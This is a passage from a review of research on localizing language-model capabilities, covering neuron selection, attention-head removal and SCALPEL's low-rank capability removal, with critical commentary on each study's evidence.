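Comparing datasets suggests that some of the neurons are of this general kind. The GSM8K neurons overlapped by 92% with those for MetaMath, another mathematics collection, but also by 42% with those for film reviews. The film-review neurons overlapped by only 43% with those for labelling emotions, even though both tasks are about sentiment. The code neurons were the most distinct, overlapping by 13% to 15% with the others.

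### Training the selected neurons

To test whether these neurons are responsible for the ability, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned only them. For comparison, they trained an equal number of random neurons and, separately, set the selected neurons to zero and trained all the rest. The table gives accuracy for Llama2-7B after ten passes through the training data.

| Neurons trained | GSM8K | Emotions | Code |
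|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 17.6 | 40.8 |
| Selected (0.15%) | 25.8 | 44.9 | 55.7 |
| Random (0.15%) | 5.3 | 15.0 | 53.1 |
| All others (99.85%) | 25.1 | 50.0 | 46.5 |

Training the selected neurons worked far better than training random ones on two of the three datasets. But the model learned about as much on GSM8K without training them, and more on emotions, so training them is efficient but not necessary for the model to improve. With a lower threshold, which selects more neurons, the model reached 24.3% on GSM8K after five passes of training random sets, compared with 25.8% for the selected ones.

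It is also unclear what the model learned. Huang and colleagues list multiple choice among the skills GSM8K requires in their setup. If each question had four options, an accuracy of 25% would be no better than guessing, and training may have only taught the model to name an option. The results across datasets are consistent with this. Training the neurons for emotions raised GSM8K accuracy by 24 points, while training the GSM8K neurons raised it by 25. Training the GSM8K neurons also raised the MetaMath score by 22 points, but it raised scores on code by 12 and film reviews by 10 as well.

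Erasing the neurons by setting them to zero had equally broad effects. Erasing the emotion neurons lowered accuracy on emotions by 14 points, while erasing the code neurons lowered accuracy on emotions by 16. Erasing random neurons had almost no effect, so the selected neurons clearly matter, but they fail a specificity test that compares damage across tasks. The experiment can't show whether mathematics depends on the selected neurons, because the untrained model already scored zero on GSM8K.

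### Improving a task by removing heads

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, tried to improve a task without any training. They searched for up to three attention heads whose removal makes the model better at it:

1. Set each head's output to zero in turn, and measure accuracy on a discovery set.
2. Keep the ten heads whose removal helps most.
3. Test all 175 sets of one, two or three of these heads on the same data, and choose the best.
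4. Fix that choice, then compare the altered model with the intact one on separate test questions.

They did this for three models, each with about three billion weights and 576 or 672 attention heads. The table shows the percentage-point gain in accuracy on the test questions.

| Model | Arithmetic | Yes-or-no questions | Choosing a sentence ending | Python programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 13.1 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
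| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 5.2 |

All twelve changes are gains, and the largest raised SmolLM3's arithmetic score from 70.4% to 83.5%. Choosing the heads on separate data prevents the search from inflating the test scores. Some gains are small enough to be noise, though. A 1.6-point gain on the 500-problem programming test is eight more correct programs. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much the chosen heads would change with a different discovery sample.

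The answer to the question in the paper's title is therefore yes for these models and tasks, but the heads it identifies were interfering with arithmetic rather than performing it, since removing them helps. The comparison with the intact model uses the same benchmark, so it doesn't measure how much the removal hurts performance elsewhere.

Their mathematical model suggests that there may be a cost. A small attention model with three heads learns two tasks, $A$ and $B$. One input, $U$, is irrelevant to task $A$, but task $B$ needs it with a weight of $a$. The model has to use the same weight $w$ for both, so the errors it causes are

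$$R_A = w^2, \qquad R_B = (w - a)^2.$$

Training minimises the total by setting $w = a/2$. With $a = 2$, the weight is 1 and each task has an error of 1. Deleting the head that carries $U$ sets the weight to 0, which removes the error on task $A$ but raises the error on task $B$ to 4.

Nguyen and colleagues proved that when training starts from very small random weights, each input ends up almost entirely in one head, chosen at random. Task $A$ and task $B$ each have an input of their own. Deleting the head with $U$ harms neither of those inputs if both are in other heads, which happens with probability $(2/3)^2 = 4/9$. This is one way a well-trained model could contain heads that hurt a particular task. They don't claim that it explains the gains in the language models. Measuring the altered models on other benchmarks would be a good first step towards checking whether it does.

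### A small change to many weight matrices

All these methods choose whole neurons, heads or layers. *SCALPEL* (Fu, Duan and Cai, 2026) argues that this is too coarse, because one component can serve several abilities and one ability can depend on many components. It represents a capability as a small change to weight matrices throughout the model, and looks for the change that removes that capability.

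They use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common fine-tuning method that leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The rank $r$ is 2, so $A$ picks out two directions in the input and $B$ adds to the output along two directions. The change can therefore alter a component's response to some inputs while leaving its response to most others nearly unchanged. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, the change has 8,192 adjustable numbers, compared with 4.2 million in the matrix itself.

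Training lowers the log-probability of a right answer relative to that of a wrong one, such as "bonjour" relative to "adios" as the French for "hello". A penalty on the change's output for general text protects other abilities, and two more penalties keep the change small and sparse. The aim is to make the two answers equally likely, but the loss as written keeps falling past that point, so it also rewards making the wrong answer more likely than the right one.

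Fu and colleagues compared SCALPEL with eight ways of ranking components in Llama-3.2-1B. Each method could alter only its ten most important components for a task. For the eight ranking methods, the researchers corrupted those components with noise. The table compares SCALPEL with attribution patching. General ability is the score on 24 kinds of task. Before any change, that score was 0.50 and perplexity on ordinary text was 11.1.

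| Capability removed | SCALPEL: accuracy drop | Perplexity | General ability | Patching and noise: accuracy drop | Perplexity | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.20 | 11.2 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| Common sense | 0.21 | 11.2 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 15.7 | 0.36 |
| Indirect object | 0.43 | 11.2 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 19.7 | 0.25 |
| Moral reasoning | 0.28 | 11.1 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 12.4 | 0.47 |
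| Analogies | 0.20 | 11.1 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 12.3 | 0.46 |

SCALPEL removed more of each capability with much less damage to everything else. In six models from different developers, it also lowered common-sense accuracy by 0.10 to 0.38, while general ability fell by at most 0.03. These side effects look far smaller than those of selective pruning, which deletes whole neurons, although the tasks and measures differ.

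However, the comparison favours SCALPEL, because it trained its changes to protect other abilities, while the components chosen by the eight rankings only had noise added to them. Training the same kind of change on components chosen by attribution patching, or at random, would show how much the choice of components matters. The removal tests were also small. Each task had 200 to 400 examples, a tenth of them used for testing, so a drop of 0.20 is only four to eight answers.

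Fu and colleagues also tried ranks of 1, 4 and 8. Rank 2 gave the most even results, which they take as evidence that capabilities occupy few dimensions. They note, however, that the change they find may be neither unique nor minimal. With so few test questions, the differences between ranks could easily be noise.

They then treat how much each layer changes as a measure of how strongly it encodes the capability. Hase and colleagues' results cast doubt on this. Training changes the layers where it can most easily disrupt the answer, which may not be the layers that compute the answer. The change could also suppress the capability without removing it. Testing whether brief retraining restores the capability would be a useful check.

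Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also moved from explanation towards use. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a pivot from "ambitious reverse-engineering", which they still consider far out of reach, to solving problems that bear directly on AI safety and measuring progress on concrete tasks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic over the past year, from trying to fully understand models by decomposing them into components to doing work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.
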